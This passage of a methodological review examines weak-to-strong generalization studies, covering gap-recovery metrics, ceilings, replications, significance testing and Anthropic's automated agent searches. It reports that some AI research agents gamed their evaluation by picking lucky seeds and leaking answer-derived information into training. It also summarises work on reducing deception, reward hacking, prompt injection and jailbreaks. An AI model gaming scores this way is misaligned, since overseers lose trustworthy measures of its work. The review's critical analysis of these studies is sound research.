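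- **Misleading features:** when a character in the prompt endorsed one of two mathematics solutions at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation cost most methods less than 5 points.
- **Unbalanced data:** the task was to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones after training on data that was at least 99% safe. Only a probe trained on a separate, easy dataset scored above 0.75 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.
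- **Questions without a factual answer:** methods were about as confident in judging political opinions as in judging mathematics.

These scores somewhat overstate how well the unsupervised probes perform, because the team used correct labels to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true".

Canavan and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations were probably too optimistic. They did not test weak-to-strong finetuning, so it is unknown whether weak labels would have helped. They should help on some tasks, such as one built by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the rule was unrelated to what the model had learned about good poems. A supervisor that had learned the rule, even imperfectly, could teach it to the model. A small gain on such a task would be more informative than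 one on a benchmark where random labels recover most of the gap.

### Ensembles of equal compute

Some new methods train several supervisors or students, and using more models often improves results by itself. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) separates this effect from the effect of its Bayesian method for combining supervisors, which it tests with and without the auxiliary confidence loss. In the higher-scoring version, the student reached 79.3% with one supervisor, 85.3% with a naive combination of five, and 86.6% with the Bayesian combination. Using more supervisors therefore accounts for 6.0 points of the 7.3-point gain. In the lower-scoring version, the naive combination scored 83.2% and the Bayesian one 83.1%.

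The fair baseline is less obvious when a method trains several models in sequence. On chess, Burns and colleagues improved on naive finetuning by adding two models of intermediate size between the weak supervisor and the final student, with each model supervising the next. Each of the three training steps used 50,000 new puzzles, so the method used 150,000 in total, while the naive student had 50,000. A naive student trained on 150,000 puzzles would be a closer match, although the extra weak labels could also teach it to copy the supervisor more closely.

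Researchers could also use the extra compute to train several naive students and take a majority vote. Suppose three students each score 80%, all three copy the supervisor's error on 18% of questions, and their other errors are independent. Any two students then differ in correctness on about 4% of questions, and the majority vote scores 81.9%. That 1.9-point gain is larger than trust filtering's median gain in question answering, and it requires no new method. This estimate is optimistic because students tend to err on the same borderline questions, and voting would gain nothing if each student's answer to those questions were a coin flip.

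Agrawal and colleagues found that combining weak supervisors improved the supervisors' own results by up to 4% on familiar data. The combined supervisors are therefore also a baseline, because the strong model has added nothing if they match the student at the same total size.

### When the ceiling is wrong

PGR also depends on the strong ceiling, which papers seldom examine as closely as the student. If researchers train the ceiling model badly, the gap looks narrower and every method appears to recover more of it. Suppose the model would reach 90% with good training on correct labels, but the researchers stop too soon and measure 82%:

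| Model | Accuracy | PGR with a ceiling of 90% | PGR with a ceiling of 82% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Naive finetuning | 76% | 30% | 50% |
| New method | 78% | 40% | 67% |

The new method leads by 2 points of accuracy with either ceiling, but its lead in PGR grows from 10 points with the good ceiling to 17 with the poor one. Naive finetuning with the poor ceiling also seems better than the new method with the good one, which could mislead anyone comparing two papers. It is easy to undertrain the ceiling model by mistake, because short training suits students that learn from weak labels but may be too short for a model that learns from correct ones.

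The choice of training method can change the ceiling just as much. On a subset of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that the same models, trained on correct labels, averaged 72% with a linear probe and 82% with full finetuning. In another experiment, they gave reward-modeling students an extra stage of training on the text of the replies, without the preference labels. That stage also improved models trained on correct labels, so they retrained the ceiling models with it, and PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 points.

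More data can also raise the ceiling, which is the score from finetuning on correct labels. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, the ceiling rose by about 10 points. The unsupervised methods improved less, and most did not improve at all. On GSM8K, ICM's 77.0% is 96% of the way from the untrained score to the ceiling in the original paper, but it would be only about 72% of the way to a ceiling 10 points higher. Both percentages are useful, because the first compares ICM's labels with the same number of correct ones, while the second also reflects skills that the extra examples probably taught the model.

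*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) shows how much the choice of ceiling matters when reward models are tested on a new kind of data. Its method, ANCHOR, scored 0.92 points higher on average than naive finetuning. Naive finetuning scored 1.15 points below a strong model trained on correct labels from the original data, and 6.37 points below one trained on correct labels from the new data. ANCHOR therefore closed 80% of the gap to the first ceiling and 14% of the gap to the second.

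On the original kind of data, ANCHOR's students scored 0.11 points above their ceiling on average. When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow, PGR is unreliable and accuracies are more informative. For example, if the supervisor scores 88%, the student 89% and the ceiling 90%, PGR is 50%. If the measured ceiling were one point lower, PGR would be 100%, and if it were one point higher, 33%.

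Even a well-trained ceiling is not a true upper limit, because a supervisor may have learned things that the strong model has not. In the 180 runs described above, strong models trained on correct labels reached 86.3% accuracy. On questions that these models got wrong and the supervisor got right, the weak-to-strong students were right 42.2% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* attributes this entirely to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. But some of it may be luck, since a strong model retrained on correct labels with another seed would also get some of those questions right. Training a second ceiling model would show how many it gets right.

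## Independent repetitions of weak-to-strong experiments

When researchers train both their own method and its baselines, the result can depend on choices their paper does not describe. Another group that repeats the experiment with different models and code will make many of those choices differently. Few groups have set out to repeat weak-to-strong experiments, but several have rerun parts of them while testing something else.

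### A replication on 21 datasets

The most thorough repetition comes from EleutherAI, which used Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The team took the 22 language datasets from the 2023 paper, used one of them (SciQ) both with and without its supporting passages, and added two more, for a total of 25. On four of these, the supervisor, student and ceiling all had an area under the ROC curve above 0.999, so there was nothing to recover, and only the other 21 were informative.

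Each dataset had four parts. The supervisor learned from correct answers in one part and labelled two others, one to train the student and one to decide when to stop training it. The team kept the correct answers in the fourth part for the final test. All models trained with LoRA for up to three passes through the data, whereas Burns and colleagues had used two passes and found no benefit from LoRA.

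The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets. If each result were a coin flip, this would happen about once in two million attempts. The basic effect therefore does not depend on OpenAI's models or training recipe. But EleutherAI used the auxiliary confidence loss by default, so these students were not naively finetuned. Naive finetuning can't have been much worse, because the team found no loss that was convincingly better.

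The team also tried to improve on this result in several ways:

- **Relabelling:** the trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the model learned from the new labels. The team did this twice. Even a copy that imitated the new labels perfectly would do no worse than the student that produced them, and it might copy fewer of the supervisor's errors.
- **Other losses:** one loss penalised the student for uncertain predictions. Another trained the student only on examples about which it was still unsure.
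- **Probes:** simple classifiers learned to predict the weak labels from the activations in Llama's middle layer. The team used them to answer the test questions directly, to replace the weak labels, or to discard the examples on which probe and label disagreed most (usually 10% of the data).

None of these gave a consistent gain, and the probe methods did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already draw out nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks. The experiment could also have missed small gains. If a method's gain varied between datasets with a standard deviation of 2 points, an experiment with 21 datasets could reliably detect only an average gain of about 1.2 points or more. The team does not mention repeating any run with another seed.

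### Sixteen wins and five losses

The confidence loss came closest to an improvement. It beat naive finetuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, but neither of the two significance tests that EleutherAI ran reached the 5% level. Both were one-sided, meaning they tested only whether the confidence loss was better. A third test, the sign test, ignores the size of each difference. Its p-value is the chance of getting at least 16 heads in 21 fair coin flips, which is 1.3% (27,896 of the 2,097,152 possible sequences).

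| Test | What it uses | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | Number of wins | .013 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Wins and losses, ranked by size | .079 |
| Paired t-test | The differences themselves | .135 |

The tests give different results because the losses were larger than most of the wins. The Wilcoxon test ranks the 21 differences from smallest (1) to largest (21), ignoring their direction, and adds up the ranks of the losses. If the two methods were equally good, this sum would average 115.5. A p-value of .079 corresponds to a sum of about 75, so the five losses had an average rank of about 15, compared with just under 10 for the 16 wins. The confidence loss helped a little on a typical dataset, but on a few it hurt by more than it usually helped.

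The right test depends on the question. The sign test suits someone who wants to know how often the confidence loss wins, by any margin. The t-test suits someone who cares about average performance, where one large defeat can cancel several small wins. Researchers need to choose the test before they see the results. If two methods are equally good and a researcher runs all three tests but reports only the lowest p-value, a significant result will turn up about 7% of the time instead of 5%. The p-value of .013 has this problem too, because the test was chosen after the count of 16 was known.

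EleutherAI also tried about ten other changes to the training or the labels. Correcting for 11 comparisons lowers the 5% threshold to .0045, and even the sign test's p-value is above that. The correction may be too strict here, because the 2023 paper had already singled out the confidence loss as promising.

The t-test does not show that the confidence loss is useless either. Its p-value implies an average gain about 1.1 standard errors above zero. If the true gain were that large relative to its spread, an experiment would need about 130 datasets to have 80% power. A smaller next step would be to repeat all 21 comparisons with new seeds and see whether the large drops in performance recur. Repeating only the five comparisons where the confidence loss did worse would bias the result in its favour, because some of those drops were probably bad luck and would shrink.

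### Model size and the original claim

Burns and colleagues found that their confidence loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning for smaller students, which gives little reason to expect a benefit at these model sizes.

To compare the two studies, EleutherAI estimated where its models would fall on OpenAI's charts, assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of a model's size. By this rule, Llama 3 8B has about 1/60,000 of GPT-4's compute and 256 times that of its supervisor. OpenAI's 55-point gain in PGR came from a student with roughly 10 million times its supervisor's compute. The rule is crude, because developers have trained many small open models on far more text than it implies. Even so, the compute gaps in the two experiments differ so much that the replication cannot refute OpenAI's large-gap result. Sixteen wins out of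 21 is, if anything, slightly better than one would expect from OpenAI's charts for models of this size.

OpenAI's developers attach a similar condition to their code release. They warn in the documentation that the code is not well tested and does not use exactly the same settings as the paper, but they report qualitatively similar results "when using large model size gaps and multiple seeds". Anyone who trains one small student once should therefore not expect to reproduce the published pattern.

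*Getting started with AI alignment research*, a beginner's guide to the code, reports one such run. GPT-2, the supervisor, scored 65.0%. The next larger model, GPT-2 Medium, scored 69.9% when trained on correct labels and 65.5% when trained on GPT-2's labels, for a PGR of 10%. A second copy of GPT-2, trained on the first copy's labels, scored 65.2%. With the same labels, GPT-2 Medium therefore beat the second copy of GPT-2 by only 0.3 points, which is well within the noise of a single run.

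Many later experiments, including those of Lang and colleagues, depend on the same code. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reused most of that code to study how well a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learns from 28 small supervisors. EleutherAI based its code partly on OpenAI's and published a command-line option for each of its variants. Shared code makes replication easier, but an error in it could affect several results that look independent.

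### Baselines as unplanned replications

Papers that propose a new method often include both naive finetuning and the confidence loss among their baselines. Comparing the results for those two baselines repeats OpenAI's comparison.

In the experiments of Lang and colleagues, the effect of the confidence loss depended on the supervisor. On BoolQ, the confidence loss lowered PGR from 3.9% to −10.8% with GPT-2 as the supervisor (accuracy fell 3.7 points), but raised it from 17.6% to 32.9% with the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model (accuracy rose 1.7 points). The student and the questions were the same, so a paper that tested only one of these supervisors could have reported a gain or a loss, depending on which one it used.

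Yao and colleagues found that the confidence loss slightly improved students from the GPT-2 family on a harmlessness dataset, averaged over three seeds. Some of the same researchers later tested it on more models and a second dataset. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, report 12 comparisons, with students of up to 14 billion parameters. (This is not the group that measured frozen controls.)

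The table below lists these results. Its compute gaps are estimates from EleutherAI's rule, which squares the ratio of student size to supervisor size.

| Experiment | Compute gap | Wins for the confidence loss | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, 21 datasets | 256 times | 16 of 21 | Not stated |
| Lang and colleagues, GPT-2 supervisor | 13,000 times | 2 of 3 | +0.7 |
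| Lang and colleagues, Qwen supervisor | 60 times | 2 of 3 | +1.0 |
| Yao and colleagues, harmlessness | 4 to 150 times | Slight gain overall | Bar charts only |
| Xu and colleagues, harmlessness | 4 to 60 times | 1 of 6 | −0.1 |
| Xu and colleagues, helpfulness | 4 to 60 times | 6 of 6 | +0.6 |

In the papers that give counts, the confidence loss did better in 27 of 39 comparisons. That is more than chance would usually produce, although many of the comparisons share models, datasets or code. The most likely explanation is a small average benefit at modest gaps, with a risk of larger drops in performance on particular tasks, as in EleutherAI's results.

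The dataset seems to matter more than the size of the gap between the models. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the same six pairs of models gave six wins on one dataset and five losses on the other. The largest gap in the table, between GPT-2 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, did not produce the largest gain. Three datasets are too few to test OpenAI's finding that the benefit grows with the gap, but they don't support it.

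The confidence loss's two largest wins on helpfulness, of 1.7 and 1.3 points, may be due more to poor results from naive finetuning than to the confidence loss itself. With the smallest Qwen model as supervisor, the naively finetuned 14-billion-parameter student scored 66.0%, while a student half its size scored 68.5%. All four alternative losses beat naive finetuning on the larger student, by 1.4 to 3.2 points. Naive finetuning also came last by more than a point when a stronger model supervised the same student, so the cause is more likely to be settings that suit naive finetuning badly at this size than one unlucky seed. A single bad baseline run could still produce all four leads in the first comparison, because they are measured against the same baseline score.

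These tables also include a repeat test of reverse losses, which had looked convincing in Yao and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments. In the same paper's Pythia experiments, reverse losses did better in only 7 of 12 settings, and coin flips would give at least seven wins 39% of the time. The researchers suggest that Pythia supervisors produce less noisy labels, which would leave less for a reverse loss to correct. In Xu and colleagues' later experiments, reverse cross-entropy won all six comparisons on helpfulness but only one of six on harmlessness, where it lowered the Qwen students' scores by 0.5 to 1.1 points. The advantage of reverse losses therefore seems to depend on the models and the data.

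### How well authors tune a borrowed method

One weakness of baseline rows as replications is that researchers have little reason to spend computing time tuning a competitor's method. The confidence loss has more to tune than naive finetuning, because its users must also choose the maximum weight α, the length of the warm-up and the rule for the rounding threshold. Xu and colleagues note that the warm-up needs careful tuning.

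No other group is known to have copied OpenAI's version exactly, in which α rose to 0.5 or 0.75 depending on the student's size. EleutherAI used 0.5 and, because its software processed one example at a time, set the threshold to the median of the last 32 predictions. Yao and colleagues lowered α to 0.2 because they trained in small batches and wanted to limit the instability that the extra term can cause. With α at 0.2, the student's answer cannot outweigh a confident label from the supervisor. If the supervisor gives an example a probability of 0.1 and the student answers yes, the blended label is 0.28, which still favours no, whereas an α of 0.75 would give 0.775, which favours yes.

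A poor score for the confidence loss in the table may only mean that nobody tuned it for that task, so the score is weak evidence against the method. A gain over naive finetuning is somewhat more informative if the researchers also chose suitable settings for naive finetuning.

### The large gap remains untested

A search in December 2026 found no test of the confidence loss on open models with a weak-to-strong gap close to OpenAI's. The closest tests each met only some of these criteria.

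*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* follows EleutherAI's setup and uses the confidence loss in all 180 of its training runs. Based on its average accuracies, students with 7 to 9 billion parameters recovered 46% of the gap when trained by supervisors with 1 to 3 billion. But the paper does not include naive finetuning, so it can't show what the confidence loss contributed.

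It does suggest one reason repetitions disagree. Students gained more from weak labels on tasks where the supervisor and the untrained student made different mistakes. The correlation between the similarity of the two models and the gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the difference in their accuracy. Replacing either model changes how much their mistakes overlap, so two careful experiments on the same dataset could give different results.

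*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses a much larger student, Llama 3 70B, with an 8-billion-parameter supervisor. Before the paper's own improvements, PGR was 7% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and 36% on the harder MATH problems. With two DeepSeek models it was 51% and 66%. The basic effect therefore extends to larger open models and to generated answers, but its size varies widely. The lowest PGR is close to no effect, since the student beat its supervisor by only 0.4 points out of a gap of about 5.6. The paper does not report results for the confidence loss.

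Researchers on Anthropic's 2026 project also reran earlier methods before starting their automated search. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that most of their baselines, which included training on weak labels, reached a PGR of only about 0.2. They do not list the confidence loss among these baselines.

Open models now make a direct test possible. By EleutherAI's rule, a 10-million-fold gap in compute requires a student with about 3,200 times as many parameters as its supervisor, which is almost exactly the ratio between Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Training such a student is expensive, but the claimed effect is so large that the experiment would need few runs. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling were 20 points, a 55-point rise in PGR would mean 11 points of accuracy. Under the noise assumed in the earlier power calculations,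 one run per method on 1,000 questions can detect a gain of 4.7 points. A handful of datasets would therefore be enough to tell whether the effect is near its published size, and students of intermediate size would show whether it grows with the compute gap.

### Why so few people repeat experiments

Alignment researchers who have discussed the shortage of replications online mostly blame a lack of money and of people whose job is to do them. One, who had struggled to reproduce several well-received safety papers, estimated that a junior researcher could check how solid a paper is in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could check most of the important safety papers for about $200,000 a year. Others offered from $500 for a single replication to at least $100,000 for an organisation that did this regularly, provided the people involved were competent.

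Funding replications would not settle what counts as a failed one. Several researchers noted that many papers replicate only in part, and that whether this matters depends on what the paper claimed. A replication can also fail because the original authors left out a detail, so some researchers want replicators to contact them before publishing a verdict. Criticizing a specific paper is also socially difficult, and the researcher who raised the problem declined to name the paper that had prompted the complaint.

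## An automated search for higher scores and where its gains held

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which AI agents searched for better weak-to-strong methods. The agents' best method recovered nearly all of the performance gap, a far larger improvement than most papers in this field report. Anthropic then tried two of the agents' ideas on new datasets and one on a production model, so the study shows how well a large gain holds up outside the original experiment.

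### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong student. They chose these models because the gap between them was wide, the supervisor did better than guessing, and each finetuning run took less than two hours. The three tasks were to judge which of two chatbot replies people preferred, whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and whether a piece of code was. Each task had two test sets, one similar to the training data and one with harder questions or questions from other sources.

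The team prepared five baselines:

- training on the weak labels;
- training only on the labels the supervisor was confident about;
- unsupervised elicitation;
- critic training, in which the student learns to write critiques that help the supervisor judge;
- prompting the student without any training.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning the first four. Their best PGR on chat preferences was 0.23.

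Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. The agents shared findings and code, but did not have the correct answers to the training or test questions. They sent their predictions for the test questions to a server, which returned a PGR. The best PGR reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and model costs.

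The comparison of 0.97 with 0.23 measures the search as a whole. The researchers tuned four existing methods for a week, while the agents could invent methods and score as many as they liked. The same amount of effort might have raised the existing methods' scores too.

### How the test set became a validation set

Researchers use a validation set to choose between methods and a test set to measure the one they chose. The test questions were not in the training data, but the agents used their scores on those questions to decide what to try next and which results to keep. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set "essentially" a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore the highest of many noisy scores on the same questions, and is probably too high.

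Some agents selected directly for lucky random seeds. In an extreme case, an agent trained a method with many seeds, used the best-scoring student to train the next generation, and repeated this. Part of that student's lead may be real, because some seeds do produce better models. But the agent could identify the student only from scores based on the correct answers, so using it as a supervisor let information from those answers into the training, which a weak-to-strong experiment is meant to prevent.

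The agents also found other ways to exploit the scoring and the datasets. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified such entries, but its examples come from mathematics and coding. It does not say whether the 0.97 result involved selected seeds. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of searching.

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) describes a safeguard against mistaking a lucky seed for a real gain. An agent tunes programs that steer spacecraft, and it can search freely because no result counts until it passes three checks. The researchers measure how much scores vary between seeds, retrain the best configuration with fresh seeds, and remove the agent's changes one at a time to see which ones matter.

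### What the winning methods competed with

The highest-scoring method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail has a PGR of 0.93. It first uses a probe to find a direction inside the student that separates the two answers consistently, whichever comes first. Training then gives more weight to examples on which the probe and the supervisor agree. Finally, the method makes small random changes to the student's added weights and moves towards those that make the student's answers more confident and more consistent when the order is swapped.

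It does this with 16 seeds and combines the 16 students' predictions, discarding the most extreme ones. As the team describes them, none of the five baselines is an ensemble. A fair baseline would combine 16 naively finetuned students, each tested with the replies in both orders. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much of the 0.93 comes from the new training method and how much from averaging.

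Averaging is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because methods that produce a single student also scored well:

| Method | What it does | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| EM posterior | Corrects weak labels using the untrained student's own preferences | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Trains on the half of the labels that best fit the student's internal representation of the text | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Trains on the supervisor's most confident half, then on everything at half the learning rate | 0.68 |

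The last of these is surprisingly simple. One of the human-tuned baselines also trained on confident labels, but no baseline scored above 0.23. Returning to the full dataset may help a lot, or the baseline may have been far from its best settings.

### New datasets and a production model

The team applied two of the agents' ideas from the chat task to mathematics and coding. They could adjust the settings for each new dataset but not add or remove parts of the method. They then tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness.

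| Test | Idea | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences, scored repeatedly during the search | Top idea | PGR 0.97 |
| Mathematics | Top idea | PGR 0.94 |
| Coding | Top idea | PGR 0.47 |
| Mathematics | Second idea | PGR 0.75 |
| Coding | Second idea | Made results worse |
| Claude Sonnet 4, helpfulness | EM posterior | +0.5 points, within noise |

The top idea's PGR of 0.94 in mathematics is good evidence that it was more than a lucky fit to the chat questions. Most baselines had a PGR of about 0.2, and neither run-to-run variation nor some extra tuning could plausibly explain so large a difference. On coding, the top idea still scored twice as high as the best human-tuned method, but its lead was about a third as large as on chat. Wen and colleagues attribute the second idea's failure on coding to its heavy reliance on the answers the student gave before training, which were much less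 accurate on code than on mathematics.

The production test on Sonnet 4 used a different method from the one that scored 0.97. Anthropic's summary describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies it as the EM posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78 on chat. The table therefore does not show a single method's gain falling from 0.97 to nothing.

The way this method works helps to explain the result. It treats the untrained student's preference as a starting estimate, and the weak label as evidence whose reliability it has to learn. For a question with possible answers A and B and a weak label of A, Bayes' rule gives

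odds of A = (student's odds of A) · P(label A if A is right) / P(label A if B is right)

Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time on questions of this kind. The fraction is then 0.7/0.3, or 2.3. If the untrained student gives A a probability of 20%, the corrected probability is 37%, so the method overrules the label. If the student gives A 45%, the corrected probability is 66% and the label stands. The method changes the label only when the student is more than 70% confident in B. If the student has only slight preferences, nearly every label stays the same, and the method is little more than ordinary training on weak labels.

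Wen and colleagues found that Sonnet 4's base model had preferences too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that they failed to draw those preferences out because they only asked the model to choose A or B with a single token. Letting it reason before answering might have worked better. This explanation is plausible, but they have not tested it. The 0.5-point gain also came from the best of several configurations, so the true effect may be smaller. The gain is within the noise, but a real gain of about that size is still possible.

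### When reusing a test set does little harm

Repeatedly consulting the same test set can produce methods that work only on that set, though this has happened less often than one might expect. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which other groups collected new test sets for two famous image benchmarks, or compared the public and final rankings of more than 100 machine-learning competitions. Scores on the new image tests were lower, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over, and the competitions showed little overfitting.

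Bertran and colleagues propose that successful methods are usually simple to describe. A short description can hold little information about a particular set of test questions, which leaves little room for overfitting. They tested this with Claude agents on eight datasets, including one for reward modeling. Each agent tried methods, sometimes several hundred, and saw only their scores on a validation set. The researchers also scored the results on data the agent never used. The two sets of scores stayed close on all eight datasets.

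They then had a model summarise each successful method in at most 32 tokens, and gave the summary to a new agent that had the training data but no validation scores. At 38 of 41 stages of the search, the new agent came within 5% of the original score or beat it. In another experiment, the searching agent learned only whether each attempt had beaten its previous best. It did at least as well on the separate data as an agent that saw exact scores.

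The second experiment also allows a mathematical guarantee. If the validation data can influence the final model only through one of M possible messages, then with probability 1 − δ

difference between validation accuracy and true accuracy ≤ √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of validation items. Over 50 attempts, the seventh improvement can arrive in about 14 million different patterns of "better" and "not better". Because the formula uses the logarithm of M, even 14 million messages allow a difference of at most 4.7 points with 5,000 items, compared with 2.4 points for the first attempt. These figures divide a 5% risk of error equally among seven improvements.

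This is reassuring for large gains but less so for small ones. The same formula requires about 110,000 items to keep the difference below 1 point at the seventh improvement. A tighter version of the bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points in the experiments, and Bertran and colleagues observed differences of up to 1.9 points. A 1.9-point difference hardly matters for a method that leads by 20 points, but it is larger than many published weak-to-strong gains. Their criterion for a successful reproduction also allows a score to fall from 90% to 85.5%.

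The comparison with separate data also cannot detect a lucky seed, because it scores the same trained model twice, and a model that is better thanks to its seed will do well both times. The new agents retrained from scratch, which would reveal a lucky seed only if its advantage exceeded the 5% margin.

The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 stages, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on separate data. New agents working from short descriptions failed to reproduce any of these 38 results, and failed on 6 of the other 64.

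Anthropic's weak-to-strong search falls between these two conditions. Its agents had no correct answers to copy, but they had the test questions and submitted predictions for individual questions instead of trained models. The scores were also more useful to them than to Bertran and colleagues' agents, which already had correct labels for training, because they had only the supervisor's imperfect labels and whatever the student model had already learned.

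Noise can also look like overfitting. Earlier research agents for machine-learning competitions would have had medal rates 9 to 13 percentage points higher if they had chosen their final entries by test score instead of validation score. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) built an agent that uses the same data split throughout, hides the labels, and reserves a separate tenth of the data for choosing the final entry. It kept improving between 24 and 72 hours of searching, and they conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorised data, caused the earlier problem. If so, the remedy is more consistent measurement rather than a shorter search. For a reported gain, however, the cause makes little difference, since either one can rank the wrong method first.

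### The follow-up on ten alignment failures

Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It included tests that the agents could not see. The study had no weak supervisor, so it provides evidence about automated search, not about weak-to-strong training.

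For each of ten problems, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics card. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, and had to improve three to five benchmarks (or distinct parts of one) at once. A method's result on each benchmark was the share of the distance to a perfect result that it closed. Its score was the geometric mean of these shares, so failing to improve any one benchmark reduced the score to zero. Another benchmark was hidden from the agents.

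Chen and colleagues report these scores for the best methods, along with the larger models on which they repeated the training:

| Problem | Distance closed | Original model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B |
| Deception | 82% | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Phi 3.8B | Olmo 7B |
| Social bias | 60% | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B |
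| Privacy violation | 57% | Phi 3.8B | Phi 14B |
| Power seeking | 41% | Llama 3B | Phi 14B |
| Hallucination | 40% | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B |

The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems, and the improvements held on the larger models, four of which came from a different family. The team used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to try on larger models, so it was not a fresh test for that step. They therefore also used Petri, a tool in which one model questions another over several turns and a judge scores the worst behaviour. The team did not use these audits to select any method, and the chosen methods did better on them than the untrained models in almost every case.

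The August study also repeated more of its experiments. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 82% of the distance in the main run and 85% on average over several runs. Proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20% on average, but the researchers could not revise them after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scores, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it too high. In the seven areas where people submitted ideas, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 10.9 hours).

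Repeated runs also cast doubt on one of the April findings. Wen and colleagues compared one team of nine agents that had different starting directions with one team that did not, and the first did much better. Chen and colleagues ran seven teams of each kind on jailbreaks, and teams whose five agents started from five different human ideas did no better than teams that started from one shared idea or from none. The tasks and instructions differed, so this is not a direct replication, but the original finding was already weak evidence because it relied on a single run of each kind.

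### Large improvements that did not transfer

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a version of the study on Anthropic's blog, describes additional experiments in which gains on one benchmark often failed to carry over to others. When agents working on prompt injection could see their score on only one benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the distance on it, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two other benchmarks for the same problem. Three teams working on jailbreaks were also given one benchmark each. In the median case, their agents closed between 24% and 79% of the distance on the benchmark they could see, but the winning methods' average change on the others was close to zero.

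These improvements were far too large to be noise on the original benchmark, and more seeds or test items there would only have confirmed them. But they were real improvements at something narrower than the researchers cared about. A one-point gain on a single dataset can have the same flaw, and the flaw is harder to discover because such a small gain is difficult to measure even on the dataset where it is real.

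Differences near the top of a leaderboard may also mean little. For two problems, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions in the ranking, with 100 conversations each. Lower scores are safer:

| Position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
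| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the benefit came from reaching the middle of the ranking. On deception, the top-ranked method did no better than the middle-ranked one, but each score has a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so a modest difference in either direction is possible. Because there were only four methods per problem, the researchers treat the pattern as an open question.

The same study's tests could not detect a small loss in general abilities. The team rejected methods that significantly damaged these abilities, but with 200 or 300 questions per test, a model could lose 11 to 13 points before failing the check. On a test of following instructions, all ten winning methods scored lower than the untrained model, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. No single drop was significant, but if each method were equally likely to score higher or lower, all ten would score lower about once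 in 1,000 attempts.

### What this implies for a one-point gain

If a one-point gain shrank on a new dataset as much as the top idea's lead did between chat and coding, about a third of a point would remain. Detecting it would take nine times as many test items and training runs as detecting the full point. If exactly one of the two students is correct on 8% of items, as in the earlier power calculations, the number of test items needed rises from about 6,300 to 56,000.

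Small gains need not shrink by the same proportion. The agents combined many steps and chose them by their scores on one dataset, which favours tricks that suit that dataset. A simple change to the loss, proposed for a theoretical reason, may depend less on the dataset researchers first tried it on. Gains also don't always shrink, since the top idea kept nearly all of its PGR in mathematics.

But a small gain can change sign between datasets more easily than a large one. Suppose a method's true gain averages 1 point and varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the variation follows a normal curve, the method will be worse than the baseline on 31% of datasets, even with perfect measurement. With an average gain of 10 points and the same variation, that would almost never happen.

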